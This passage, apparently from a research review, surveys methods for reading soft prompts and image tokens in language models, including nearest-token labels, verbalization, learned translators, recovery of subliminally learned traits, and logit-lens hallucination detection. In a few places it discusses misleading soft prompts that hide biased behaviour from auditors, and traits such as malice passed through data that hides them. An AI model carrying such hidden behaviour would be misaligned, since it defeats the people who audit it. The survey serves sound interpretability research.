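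This experiment shows that misleading prompts exist. It doesn't show that ordinary training produces them, because both the starting point and the extra term favoured the target text. Still, the fact that they exist means nearest words can't be relied on as a safety check. Khashabi and colleagues imagine a company that sells a prompt for ranking job applicants. The prompt's nearest words could describe a fair procedure even if the prompt disadvantaged a minority group.

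### Labels left over from the start

Ordinary training can also leave misleading labels, because a soft prompt's nearest tokens may still be the ones it started from. In *Prompt Obfuscation for Large Language Models*, Pape, Mavali and colleagues (2024) wanted to hide system prompts, the instructions that a developer gives a chat model. They started from random tokens and trained soft prompts to make Llama 3.1 8B respond as it would to a written instruction, such as to talk like a pirate. The trained prompts reproduced the behaviour well, but their nearest tokens were mostly the random tokens they had started from. The resulting text had a similarity in meaning of 0.24 to 0.26 to the original instruction, no higher than the 0.27 for random text. A relevant word such as "summary" sometimes appeared, but a reader who did not know the instruction could not have picked it out.

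A calculation with random directions helps to explain how a label can survive training. In d dimensions, the cosine between two random directions averages zero and has a standard deviation of about 1/√d. Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, has input vectors of 2,560 numbers, which gives

1/√2560 ≈ 0.0198

Its vocabulary has about 262,000 entries. The largest of 262,000 independent draws from a normal distribution is expected to lie about 4.6 standard deviations above the average, so a random vector's best match would have a cosine of about

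4.6 × 0.0198 ≈ 0.09

The conciseness prompt in *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* was trained on this model. Its nearest tokens, including "London", were no closer than that. The earlier estimate of 0.07 assumed longer vectors and a smaller vocabulary.

Real embeddings are not random directions, so 0.09 is only a rough guide. Many rows of the table resemble each other and are not independent tries, which lowers the best match expected for a random vector. But a vector that shares what the rows have in common will have a higher cosine with all of them. *Are All Models Multimodal?* (2026) indicates how crowded real tables are. In the models it examined, the median cosine between a vocabulary row and its nearest neighbour was 0.55 to 0.63, compared with 0.11 to 0.14 for vectors from speech adapters.

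Now suppose that a prompt vector starts as a word embedding of length 1, and training adds a change of length r in a direction unrelated to any word. The dot product with the starting word stays near 1. The dot product with the best of the other words grows to roughly 0.09r, so the starting word remains the nearest until r is about 11. At r = 10, the cosine with the starting word is

1/√(1 + 10²) ≈ 0.10

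and the label has still not changed, although the added part now accounts for 99% of the vector's squared length. Training need not move vectors in random directions, and real words have close neighbours that this example leaves out. It does show that a vector can change almost completely and keep its label. At such low similarities, an irrelevant word may be a remnant of the starting point or a chance match, and the reading alone cannot distinguish them.

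### Replacing the vectors with words

A more direct test is to replace each vector with its nearest token and run the model again. *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (Patel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) states that this produces gibberish and loses all of the soft prompt's performance gain, but gives no figures for that claim.

Patel and colleagues propose two criteria for an interpretable prompt. It should be faithful, meaning that its words capture what the vectors do, and scrutable, meaning that a person can understand the words. They suggest three measures of faithfulness: the distance between the vectors and their nearest tokens, the difference in the model's output when the tokens replace the vectors, and the difference in task performance. For scrutability they use perplexity, which is low when a language model finds a text predictable. For words w₁, …, w_L it is

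exp( −(1/L) Σᵢ log P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁) )

with probabilities from GPT2-XL.

The distance measure is a poor guide to faithfulness. Khashabi and colleagues' prompts would score well on it because training kept them close to their target texts, even though those texts were unrelated to the task. Closeness to the table also does not guarantee that a model can use a vector. *Are All Models Multimodal?* used linear maps to carry speech vectors from one language model into another. Some of the mapped vectors came about as close to the second model's vocabulary as real tokens do, but the model still could not decode them. Only the measures based on output and performance would detect these failures.

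Patel and colleagues also tried to measure how much accuracy prompts lose when they are made more readable. They used RLPrompt, which searches for prompts made of real words and rewards those that improve accuracy, and added a term that favours low perplexity. They used the prompts with a small model, DistilGPT2, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Rewarding accuracy alone gave the five-word prompt "Role Owner Media Widget profoundly", with 81% accuracy. Adding a small weight on low perplexity gave "Buffer Response Pattern Cache absolutely", with 71%. Rewarding low perplexity alone gave 50%, no better than guessing. With fifteen-word prompts, the three accuracies were 78%, 69% and 50%.

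The 50% results are weak evidence of a trade-off, because the search had stopped rewarding accuracy. The remaining evidence is an accuracy drop of about ten points at a single setting, where the prompts became only slightly more readable. One of the more predictable prompts repeated "Site", "Manager" and "State", since repetition lowers perplexity without adding meaning. Patel and colleagues accept that perplexity may be a flawed measure. All of these prompts also consisted of real words from the start, so the experiment measures how much accuracy is lost when a word prompt is made more fluent, not when a soft prompt is put into words.

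Patel and colleagues compared soft prompts with prompts made of real tokens only once, using BoolQ and T5-small. The best soft prompt scored 62%. A method that restricts the prompt to real tokens scored 38%, the same as no prompt, and they think this method failed to converge. But about 62% of BoolQ's answers are "yes", so always answering "yes" would score about 62% and always answering "no" about 38%. The soft prompt may have learned only to favour "yes", which would be easy to put into words.

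### What a prefix can change

A soft prompt might be equivalent to a text that differs from its nearest words. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, prove limits on what a prefix can do. These limits help narrow down what such a text would have to express.

In an attention layer, position i gives every position j it can see a weight Aᵢⱼ. The weights add up to one, and the layer's output is the weighted sum

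tᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ

where vⱼ is a vector computed from position j. If a prefix vector receives a share a of the attention, the remaining weights shrink by the same factor:

A′ᵢⱼ = (1 − a) Aᵢⱼ,  t′ᵢ = (1 − a) tᵢ + a·vₚ

Suppose a position gives three words weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the prefix takes half of the attention. The weights become 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, so the first word still gets twice as much as the second. The prefix adds a contribution in the fixed direction vₚ, and the user's text affects only the size of that contribution. A longer prefix can add a mixture of several such directions.

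This holds within one layer when that layer's inputs are fixed. But the layer's altered output feeds the next layer, so in a deep model a prompt can indirectly change attention in later layers. Petrov and colleagues show that this indirect effect is still more limited than what retraining the weights can achieve.

Petrov and colleagues tested the consequences on small models, using prefixes with trained vectors at every layer, which can do at least as much as a soft prompt at the input. A one-layer model trained to sort numbers in ascending order reached 91% accuracy. Retraining its weights for descending order gave 85%, but a trained prefix gave 0%. Another model had learned four tasks and, with no indication of which one to perform, got each right about a quarter of the time. A prefix for any of the four raised accuracy on that task to at least 90%. In a 40-layer model, a prefix could also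 combine two known skills, sorting numbers and then adding one to each, with 93% accuracy. Accuracy was only 1% when the task was to replace each number with a count of how often it occurred, which needed a new skill. They conclude that a prefix mostly selects or combines abilities the model already has. They leave open how far this applies to large models.

The proof does not show whether a soft prompt can be put into words, because written prompts are a special case of prefixes and face the same limits. A free vector can produce more completions than a single token can. In LLaMA-7B, using each of the 32,000 tokens alone as a prompt produced 24,426 different completions, whereas varying one free vector produced at least 46,812. The theory does not settle whether a longer text could produce those completions too.

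If a soft prompt works mainly by selecting a skill, we may be able to describe its effect briefly even when no text reproduces that effect. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) report such a case in *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts*. They trained a soft prompt to make a mathematics model, based on OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS, behave like a later version of itself that had undergone reinforcement learning. The prompt closed 86.8% of the gap between the two versions' next-token predictions, mainly by making the model check its intermediate results. Written instructions with the same intent closed at most 2.1% of the gap.

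Other soft prompts can be put into words more successfully. *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* trained a model to describe soft prompts in text, and its descriptions kept 32% of the original performance on average. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) used soft prompts to help Qwen3-VL-8B detect objects in images. Given a soft prompt, the model described the objects in the training images, and these descriptions were then condensed into one instruction. The instructions matched the best prompts from automatic searches over words, which scored 12.5 on average against 14.2 for the soft prompts, though some of their content may have come from the images. Pape and colleagues found nearest-token readings useless, but they recovered fragments such as "pirate accent" by searching for real tokens that reproduced a prompt's outputs. Better wordings may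 exist than the ones these researchers tried. In *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, Ramati, Gottesman and Geva object that nearest-token reading interprets each vector separately. They instead look for a description in the representations that the model forms while it processes the prompt.

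## Asking the model what a soft prompt means

A soft prompt changes how a language model behaves, so the model might also be able to describe what the prompt means. In a method called verbalization, researchers insert the soft prompt's vectors into the model and ask it what they mean. The description draws on all the vectors together and can be any length. However, language models answer fluently whether or not they have any information to base the answer on.

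### Patching a soft prompt into a request for a description

Ramati and colleagues use InSPEcT, a form of activation patching that needs no training. They run the model on a soft prompt of n vectors and record the residual stream at each of the n positions at some layer ℓ. They then write a second prompt that lists descriptions of a few other tasks, such as "Identify the type of this email: spam or not spam", and ends with n placeholder tokens. While the model processes the second prompt, they replace the vectors at the placeholder positions in layer ℓ* with the recorded ones. The model then continues the text, and if it processes the soft prompt as a task description, the continuation should be a description in the same format.

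They tried this on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct with four tasks: grading film reviews on a two-point scale, grading them on a five-point scale, sorting news by topic, and telling subjective sentences from objective ones. For each task they trained 12 soft prompts of 7 to 56 vectors. They left out a fifth task, sorting questions by the type of answer needed, because both the prompts and the descriptions were poor.

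They scored the descriptions in two ways. Class rate is the share of the task's labels that appear in the description. ROUGE-1 measures word overlap with the closest of 8 to 10 reference descriptions, ignoring common words such as "the". The best descriptions contained every label and had a ROUGE-1 of 0.8 to 0.9. One description for the two-grade film reviews was "Identify the sentiment of a text: positive, negative, or neutral", which is right except that the task has no neutral label. Others were little more than lists, such as "Sports? Technology? Business? World?" for the news task. Both scores generally rose with the soft prompt's accuracy and length.

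Ramati and colleagues conclude that the model interprets better prompts more faithfully. But training also makes the label words more likely, and they may appear in the continuation for that reason alone. Accuracy and class rate would then rise together even if the model had no general understanding of the task. ROUGE-1 can't distinguish between these explanations, because the reference descriptions also contain the labels.

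The bias experiment is less open to this objection. SNLI is a dataset of sentence pairs, labeled by whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it, or does neither. Some words occur more often with particular labels, so a model can score well by using them as shortcuts. Ramati and colleagues trained ten soft prompts on SNLI, saved each at eight points during training, and used a second prompt to ask the model which features decide each label. Known shortcut words appeared more often in the answers than with untrained prompts, while common words and randomly chosen words appeared slightly less often.

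They then measured how far the model over-predicted the answer that goes with each shortcut word. If one sentence followed from the other in 65% of the examples containing "outside", and the model predicted this for 70%, the bias was 5 points. The average bias was positive when the description contained shortcut words and near zero when it did not. A sign test gave a p-value of about 3 × 10⁻¹¹, but this probably overstates the certainty because the data came from repeated measurements of only ten prompts. The result is a correlation, but shortcut words are not labels, so the descriptions apparently contained some information about how the prompts worked.

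InSPEcT is also hard to use on an unknown prompt, because it depends heavily on the choice of layers ℓ and ℓ*. In *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill report that most pairs of layers gave nonsense in Llama-3.1-8B. They searched all 1,024 pairs for the one whose descriptions best matched the known answers, which took about 25 minutes per task. Someone auditing an unfamiliar soft prompt has no known answer to match, so they would have to choose the layers using other prompts and hope the choice carries over.

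### Training the prompt inside a sentence

InSPEcT takes the soft prompt as it is. *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* instead changes the training so that the prompt is easier to describe. The study trained prompts of four vectors on Gemma 3 4B to imitate the model's behaviour under a known instruction, such as "Be concise." The training minimised the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the next-token probabilities P under the real instruction and Q under the soft prompt:

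D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(w) log [ P(w) / Q(w) ]

The sum runs over the vocabulary, and D is zero when the two sets of predictions are identical. If D falls from 1.00 without a prompt to 0.03 with one, the prompt has removed 97% of the divergence.

The usual kind of prompt, placed in front of the user's message, closed 97% of the gap. But when asked what the prompt meant, the model gave answers such as "Rewrite." and "You asked me to summarize your initial instruction in a concise way." When asked to describe a prompt trained to make it answer in Spanish, the model followed that instruction and wrote all its descriptions in Spanish.

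To train the other kind of prompt, the study placed the vectors in a sentence, switching at random between frames such as "Be ___.", "Act ___." and "You should ___." This prompt closed 99% of the divergence, and the model described it as "Be concise." and "Please be brief and concise." The model described the framed Spanish prompt as "Please respond in Spanish." According to the study, this works because the frame already supplies the command, so the vectors only need to encode its content, in a position where the model normally finds a word.

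The study also used sparse autoencoders trained on Gemma's text activations to compare the prompts with the real instructions. At layer 17, the reconstruction error for the unframed conciseness prompt was about 50 times that for random tokens, and framing brought it close to the random-token error. The study then counted how many of the target's active features were also active for each prompt. One target was a steering vector, rather than an instruction, that made the model write like a dramatic literary narrator.

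| Target | Divergence closed, unframed / framed | Features active for the target | Shared by the unframed prompt | Shared by the framed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Be concise" | 97% / 99% | 532 | 5 (0.9%) | 36 (6.8%) |
| Answer in Spanish | not given | 210 | 10 (4.8%) | 27 (12.9%) |
| Literary steering vector | 76% / 66% | 3,579 | 21 (0.6%) | 73 (2.0%) |

The framed conciseness prompt shared the features labelled "conciseness / summary" and "length / brevity" with the real instruction, whereas the unframed prompt shared mostly features that detect noise and anomalies. But 93% of the features active for the real instruction were missing from the framed prompt, even though the two had nearly the same effect on the output. Either most of the missing features don't matter for conciseness, or the framed prompt makes the output concise in another way.

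Part of the increase in overlap may also have little to do with meaning. A framed prompt follows "Be", as "concise" does in the real instruction, so both should activate features for the object of a command. One feature that fires on command verbs was active for every framed prompt. Comparing "Be concise" with an unrelated instruction such as "Be cheerful" could show how much of the overlap comes from the frame. For the steering vector, the overlap grew largely because the framed prompt had more active features, 92 instead of 21. All 21 features of the unframed prompt were already among the target's 3,579.

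The descriptions of the literary prompt are harder to judge because there is no correct wording. The framed version gave "Emulate J.G. Ballard." and "Be a dark, brooding, and intensely self-aware narrator.", which suit the style. It also gave "Become a conduit for the voice of Iaeb Jagthos", using a name the model seems to have made up. None of the steering vector's strongest features, which respond to words for tone such as "hypnotic", were active in either soft prompt. The descriptions fit the visible style but not the features the vector activates. *Interpretable soft prompt tuning via self-verbalization* (2026), an earlier summary of the project, also reports success with prompts that made the model give wrong answers.

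This small study covers one 4-billion-parameter model and a few targets, with a handful of sample descriptions for each. Its most useful finding is that two prompts with nearly the same effect can differ greatly in how well the model describes them. Framing is therefore promising for developers who want their own prompts to be readable, but it doesn't help an auditor who receives a finished prompt from someone else, particularly someone with something to hide.

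### Training a translator

Kongsomjit and colleagues trained a second model to describe soft prompts. They fine-tuned a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model the soft prompts were made for, on soft prompts paired with task descriptions. This required thousands of soft prompts, each trained on its own dataset.

One version was trained on synthetic classification tasks from a collection of 5,500. Each task had five related labels, such as "star", "comet", "galaxy", "planet" and "nebula". On new tasks of this kind, its output contained 80% of the correct labels on average. InSPEcT recovered none, even when its layers were chosen using the training tasks. Another version was trained on the written instructions for 539 language tasks, which were more varied. To test whether its descriptions worked as prompts, the researchers generated ten for each new task, kept the one that did best on training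 examples, and measured how closely the resulting answers overlapped with the correct ones.

The soft prompts scored about 0.70 and the translator's descriptions 0.22, so the descriptions kept 32% of the soft prompts' performance. InSPEcT's descriptions kept 13%. About 84% of the translator's descriptions did at least as well as a generic instruction to "provide your best prediction of the output", so most seem to have contained something useful about the task. The translator's descriptions also worked on GPT-4o-mini, a model from another company.

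The real task instructions did little better than the translator's descriptions, scoring only about 0.2 on the training tasks. A soft prompt is trained on hundreds of examples and may encode the expected format and many small conventions, whereas the instruction just states the task. The 32% may therefore be low mostly because the target descriptions never contained this information, rather than because the translator lost it.

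This also limits what such a translator can reveal. Kongsomjit and colleagues note that the translator learned to describe the task, but not how a soft prompt solves it. A fair and a biased prompt for ranking job applicants could be paired with the same instruction, and training would then reward the same description for both.

The translator's errors are fluent, unlike InSPEcT's, which are often visibly garbled. The translator described a prompt for grading film reviews as one for sorting sentences into invitations, calls to retweet, and other information. A reader who didn't know the task would have no reason to doubt this description.

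### Asking in context

In *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It*, asking Qwen3-VL-8B directly what the object-detection soft prompts meant failed because the model tended to name the token the vectors were initialized from, a single space. The researchers therefore had it describe the objects in the training images instead, with the soft prompt in its usual place between the image and the question.

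The written instruction condensed from those descriptions scored 12.5 on average across 20 datasets. When the researchers repeated the procedure without the soft prompt, the resulting instruction scored 12.2. Nearly all of the first instruction's value therefore came from having a capable model describe the training images.

The average gain of 0.3 points combines larger gains and losses. The soft prompt improved the written instruction on ten datasets, by an average of 1.9 points, and worsened it on the other ten, by an average of 1.4. The largest gain was 4.1 points, on aerial images. But these are single runs, and retraining the same soft prompt from different random seeds changed its score by an average of 28%. If the soft prompt contributed only noise, we would also expect an even split between gains and losses. The aerial result might be a real exception, but it would need repeating.

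The vectors contained information that the text lacked. They outperformed the written instructions on 18 of the 20 datasets, by 2.3 points on average, when the researchers moved them unchanged into a newer model, Qwen3.5-9B.

A text-only experiment in the same paper shows how much the question matters. The researchers trained four soft prompts, each ten vectors long, to make a 2-billion-parameter model add or multiply a list of numbers without written instructions. The model gave the right answer 86% to 100% of the time, depending on the prompt. All 40 vectors had the same nearest token, a rare musical symbol, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. That is far closer than the 0.09 for the conciseness prompt's nearest words, but the symbol is no more informative about the task.

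When asked about the vectors alone, the model produced fragments of Hebrew, Greek and other scripts. When the vectors came before real numbers, as in training, it could often name the operation. Asked for the "task prompt" of the vectors followed by 53 and 93, it produced "What is the sum of the two numbers: 53 and 93?" However, the model often described the task of the prompt for adding single digits as continuing a sequence, even though that prompt was 96% accurate.

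The vectors may encode "add these numbers" in a form that the model can express only when numbers are present, or they may trigger addition, and the model then describes the sum it is about to compute. In the second case, the method would still be useful for finding out what a prompt does, but the description would be of the model's behaviour rather than a translation of the vectors. It would also probably not reveal behaviour that appears only with untested inputs.

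### Recovering a trait from data that hides it

A harder test is to recover something that people can't see in the training data. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) studies subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through seemingly unrelated data. For example, a model told to love cats generates lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those lists may start to prefer cats too.

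Hu and colleagues tried to recover the hidden instruction s* from the numbers. For questions x and answers y generated under s*, they look for an instruction s that minimises

L(s) = E[ −log p(y | x, s) ]

This loss equals a constant plus the average KL divergence between the model's predictions under s* and under s. The divergence can't be negative and is zero when s = s*, so with unlimited data the true instruction gives the lowest possible loss. The paper also shows that, under mild conditions, no other text gives a loss this low.

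Searching all possible texts is impractical, so the SALVE method first trains a soft prompt of 128 vectors in place of the system prompt. It then prompts the model to repeat its system prompt. The answers are unreliable, so SALVE builds the final text one sentence at a time. In each of 12 rounds, the model generates 16 possible next sentences for each of the four best drafts, and SALVE keeps the four extended drafts that best predict the number data.

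Hu and colleagues ran this with Qwen2.5-7B five times for each of four animals, and 18 of the 20 recovered prompts named the right animal. One began "You are a highly enthusiastic and knowledgeable assistant with a profound love for cats." With the recovered prompts as instructions, the model chose the animal 88% of the time, compared with 98% with the original instructions and 4% with no instructions. Seven methods that searched for text without a soft prompt never named the animal. One of them gave GPT-5.4-mini examples of the data and the scores of earlier attempts, but its suggestions stayed generic.

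This is the best evidence so far that verbalization can reveal something a reader couldn't already see. The animal was not visible in the numbers, and a strong model given some of them could not guess it. The step-by-step search was not essential, since choosing the best of many descriptions also gave 18 out of 20. But the model's answer may again have come from the prompt's effect on its output rather than from reading the prompt as an instruction. A prompt that makes the model more likely to mention cats in every answer would also make it more likely to mention them in an answer about the system prompt.

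A low loss is not enough to show that a text captures the instruction's meaning. The loss was 0.523 with no instruction and 0.410 with the true one. SALVE reached 0.437, closing 76% of that gap. A search over real tokens reached 0.452, closing 63% of it, but the resulting text was gibberish and did not mention the animal. The proof guarantees that the true instruction fits best, but not that a text that fits nearly as well will have a similar meaning.

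Hu and colleagues also tested subsets of real preference data that could be used to make a model flattering or malicious. For almost all of the five models, at least one of three runs recovered a prompt from which another language model could often guess the trait. Prompts recovered from random subsets almost always scored near zero, so the method doesn't find sinister instructions in every dataset. The recovered prompts still contained invented details, such as the phrase "very judgmental about carbs" in a prompt for flattery.

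### What a good description proves

Researchers often check a description by using it as a prompt. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) show that this check can score a garbled string above a readable prompt on the right topic. They generated 100 responses to each of 100 ordinary prompts, then searched for other token sequences that made those responses likely. For "Describe the star formation process.", the search found a mostly garbled string with a KL divergence of 4.4 from the original. GPT-4's suggested prompt, "What leads to the creation of new stars?", was on the right topic but had a divergence of 16.3. For 92% of prompts, searches that started from GPT-4's suggestion found a closer match than the suggestion itself.

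Functional tests can therefore accept garbled text because it reproduces a behaviour. They can also reject an accurate paraphrase, because small changes in wording alter the style and length of the response. The translator's 32% and SALVE's 88% show that the descriptions contain useful information, but neither figure measures how accurately they describe the vectors.

Another check is whether the description could have been produced without the vectors. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) examined tools that answer questions about a model's activations. On one common test, a model that saw only the input text did as well as these tools or better. The paper also proposes reconstructing the text from the activation, then answering from the reconstruction. If this works as well as the tool, the tool may just be recovering the text rather than revealing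 anything the model has computed from it. A soft prompt has no original text to reconstruct, so the nearest equivalent is to describe it from the model's outputs alone.

Each of these comparisons addresses a different alternative explanation:

| Comparison | What it tests | Use on soft prompts |
|---|---|---|
| The same procedure without the soft prompt | Whether the content came from the images or the question | *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* |
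| A prompt trained on random data | Whether any soft prompt would produce a similar description | Hu and colleagues |
| A generic instruction instead of the description | Whether any instruction would have worked as well | *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* |
| A description written without access to the vectors | Whether the vectors add to what an outsider can infer | Hu and colleagues, who gave a model the training data but not the soft prompt's outputs |
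| Prompts for one task that rely on different cues | Whether the description identifies the cue as well as the task | Ramati and colleagues, in part, with SNLI |
| An edited description turned back into vectors | Whether the described content causes the behaviour | Ramati and colleagues suggest this as future work |

The last two come closest to testing the mechanism. Suppose that a model classifies film reviews by their overall meaning when given one soft prompt, and by whether they contain the word "terrible" when given another. Both prompts might give 90% accuracy, and "decide whether the review is positive or negative" would describe both. A researcher could test them on a favourable review that says "I had a terrible time leaving my seat", which the model would wrongly label negative with the second prompt. If a description of that prompt doesn't predict this error, it describes the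 task but not how the model does it.

### Newer tools that turn activations into text

Two more general tools could be applied to these inputs. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains a language model to answer questions about vectors from another model. These can be activations from any layer, differences between activations, or features from a sparse autoencoder. The oracle receives them at placeholder positions in its prompt, much as in InSPEcT, but is trained to use them. In *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues say that existing oracles give vague or invented answers. Their changes made the oracles more convenient to use but only marginally more capable.

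Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, have the same aim as a sparse autoencoder but use English in place of a list of features. A verbalizer V turns an activation h into text, and a reconstructor R turns the text back into a vector. Training reduces

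‖h − R(V(h))‖²

so the text has to contain enough information to rebuild the activation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes how the verbalizer receives h in the place of a word's embedding. In form, then, it already reads a one-vector soft prompt. The paper objects that a description can pick out an activation without correctly explaining it. If the text says that the model believes it is being tested, the activation might instead represent the artificial style of the prompt, and the usual checks would give the same result.

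As of early December 2026, there seem to be no published tests of either tool on soft prompts or visual tokens. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), for example, trained its autoencoders on layer-24 activations of Qwen3-8B from web text. One could run a soft prompt through the model to that layer, verbalize the resulting activations and measure the reconstruction error. A large error would suggest that the description had missed something, and a small one would be encouraging but would still require the same controls. Unframed soft prompts may be especially difficult, because a sparse autoencoder trained on text reconstructed one poorly.

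*Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* (2026), the closest recent work on images, starts instead from the attention heads that vision-language models use to read printed words in pictures. It finds that the same heads can produce words for image tokens that contain no text. Changing the vectors along the directions that these heads read also changed the model's answer. After one such edit, Qwen3-VL-2B described a picture of an ant as "an iPod resting on a green plant stem". Descriptions of soft prompts still lack this kind of causal evidence.

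## Applying the logit lens to image tokens

Researchers can also label image tokens with the logit lens. At a text position, its scores predict the next word, because the unembedding matrix was trained for that purpose. Image positions have no next-word target, so the model is never directly trained to produce the word "cat" at a patch of a cat's fur.

Training shapes the vectors at image positions indirectly, because later positions attend to them. These vectors have to contain information that attention can use, but they don't have to resemble word scores. No attention follows the last layer, so the model discards that layer's output at image positions, and training puts no pressure on it, even indirectly.

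Surprisingly, the logit lens often produces readable words at image token positions. One possible reason is that the same weights process every position, so layers that turn concepts into words for text may do the same for images.

### Object names in LLaVA

Neo, Ong and colleagues established the practice in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, mainly with the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5. The image encoder mixes information between patches, so they first checked whether the information about an object is at the object's own positions. They chose objects that covered about 2–4% of the picture in photographs from COCO, a large collection with labelled objects. They kept only pictures in which the model named the object when it was visible but not when noise covered it. They then replaced some of the projected vectors with an average image vector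 and counted how many correct answers became wrong.

| Replaced tokens | Average number | Describing the image | "Is there a …?" | Open questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The object's tokens | 12.6 | 33% | 15% | 33% |
| The object's tokens and their neighbours | 33.4 | 72% | 51% | 87% |
| Tokens that a gradient method rated most important | 40 | 49% | 36% | 50% |
| Random tokens | 40 | 2% | 0% | 0% |

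The paper's headline figure, a drop of over 70%, thus includes the neighbouring tokens. The selection produced 4,318 pictures, but the percentages in the description column are all multiples of 1/39 or 1/41, so they apparently come from only about 40 pictures. A related model, LLaVA-Phi, showed similar drops of 83%, 86% and 96% when the neighbours were included. Information about an object seems to stay near its place in the picture, so it is reasonable to label patches separately.

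Neo and colleagues then applied the logit lens to 170 pictures with larger objects. In the best layer for each picture, the top word was the object's name at 23.7% of the object's positions. The best layer was on average number 25.7 of 33. In Qwen2-VL-2B the figure was 6.5%, again in a late layer. The researchers used the right answer to pick the best layer, which raises both figures, but they counted only the exact name, which lowers them. On a patterned sweater, for example, the top items included "swe", "cross" and "diam", presumably the start of "diamond".

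The words may also appear too late to affect the answer. When the researchers blocked attention from the object's positions and their neighbours to the last position before the answer, accuracy fell to 82% of its normal level for layers 15 to 24 and to 89% for layers 21 to 31. Blocking it in the first ten layers had no effect. The model therefore gets much of the information for its answer from the image positions around, or somewhat before, the layers where the names become readable.

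### Detecting objects that are not there

Vision-language models sometimes describe objects that are not in the picture, an error called hallucination. Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations*, used the logit lens to find such objects. For an object o, they defined the model's internal confidence as

c(o) = max P(o | hₗ,ᵢ)

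where hₗ,ᵢ is the vector at image position i in layer l, and the maximum runs over all layers and image positions. If the model mentions a fork but no image position ever gives "fork" a high probability, the fork is probably invented.

They tested internal confidence on captions for 5,000 COCO pictures, comparing it with the probability that the model gave the object's name when it wrote the caption. Internal confidence improved mean average precision, which measures how well a score ranks real objects above invented ones, by 22% in LLaVA and 47% in InstructBLIP. InstructBLIP's language model was frozen, so the method evidently does not require retraining the language model with images.

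Jiang and colleagues also tried to remove the invented objects. Their method, ProjectAway, takes the vector t that the model forms when it reads the object's name as text, and changes every image vector h that points partly in the same direction:

h′ = h − α (h · t / ‖t‖²) t

With α = 1, this removes the component of h along t. For LLaVA, α was 3.5, which reverses the component and makes it 2.5 times as large, so the edit also pushes the model away from the object. It removed 86% of hallucinated objects from LLaVA's captions, but only 7% of real ones, presumably because real objects leave stronger or more varied traces. Because t comes from the residual stream and not from the unembedding matrix, the result supports the idea that images and words share directions more than it supports the logit lens itself.

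In a test on 500 pictures, editing out every object whose internal confidence was below a threshold reduced the number of hallucinated objects from 583 to 444 (24%) in LLaVA and from 564 to 419 (26%) in InstructBLIP. OPERA, an earlier method that only changes how the model chooses its words, reduced the counts to 462 and 472, so the improvement over OPERA was small in LLaVA and larger in InstructBLIP.

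Later work supports using the lens for objects. *Same Attention, Different Truths* (2026) found that real and hallucinated objects receive equally strong attention in the middle and late layers. Under the logit lens, however, the regions that received the most attention decoded to the object's name only when the object was real. Some hallucinations disappeared when the researchers masked a confusing region. Others persisted because the model predicted the object from the things it usually appears with. *Beyond the Global Scores* adds that a hallucinated word can have weak links to many patches, and that these links look convincing when added together. It recommends checking for one strongly matching region instead.

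### Where the labels go wrong

In the early layers, the labels are usually meaningless. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) gives the example of a plate whose patches decode to "plate", "white" and "round" only from the middle layers onward. The early vectors may not yet contain these concepts, or they may contain them in a form that the unembedding matrix does not match. The logit lens alone cannot distinguish these possibilities.

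The tokenizer also splits many object names into pieces. Qwen3-VL has a single token for "bicycle" after a space, but otherwise splits it into "b" and "icycle". Jiang and colleagues used the piece with the highest probability, while *CircuitProbe* (2025), which studies video models, added up the probabilities of all the pieces. Either rule can give the wrong result when words share a piece. For example, if a tokenizer split "seahorse" into "sea" and "horse", a photograph of a horse would seem to contain a seahorse.

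Other labels reflect what usually comes next in a text. *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) found that image patches in layers 26 to 28 often decoded to a comma, "a" or "in". After the researchers removed a component associated with text in general, the same patches decoded to words such as "bench", "refrigerator" and "deck". Nouns can also be misleading. A patch that represents "traffic" may decode to "light" because that word often comes next, even if the patch doesn't show a light.

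The length of the vector is another source of error. The logit lens normally rescales each vector before scoring it, but several papers on images write the formula without that step. Suppose that, for one patch, "cat" scores 2 and the only other word scores 1, so the probability of "cat" is 73%. If the vector were ten times as long, the scores would be 20 and 10, and the probability would be over 99.99%. The ranking within the patch would not change, but the patch would look brighter than the others in a heat map of "cat" across the picture. *Angular Supervision for Visual Object Grounding in Autoregressive Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that a few very long vectors often distort such maps, and compares only the vectors' directions.

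The logit lens can also produce a sensible word that is irrelevant to the model's answer. In a picture of several apples, Neo and colleagues found number words at background positions, as if the model had counted the apples. Replacing those tokens did not change the model's description, and the number words still appeared afterwards. Neo and colleagues suggest that the numbers may be an artefact of the language model's processing.

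Some of what a picture shows can't be described in a single word. In *Beyond Logit Lens*, Phukan, Divyansh and colleagues (2025) tested Jiang and colleagues' measure on questions that go beyond whether an object is present. If a model says that a ball is blue, the logit lens can confirm that something in the picture is blue, but that might be the sky. Words like "left" and "larger" describe how two objects relate, so they may not appear in either object's patches. The table gives mean average precision for detecting wrong answers from Qwen2-VL-7B. The random scores are high in some categories because right and wrong answers are not equally common.

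| Type of question | Random score | Logit lens | Probability of the answer | ContextualLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
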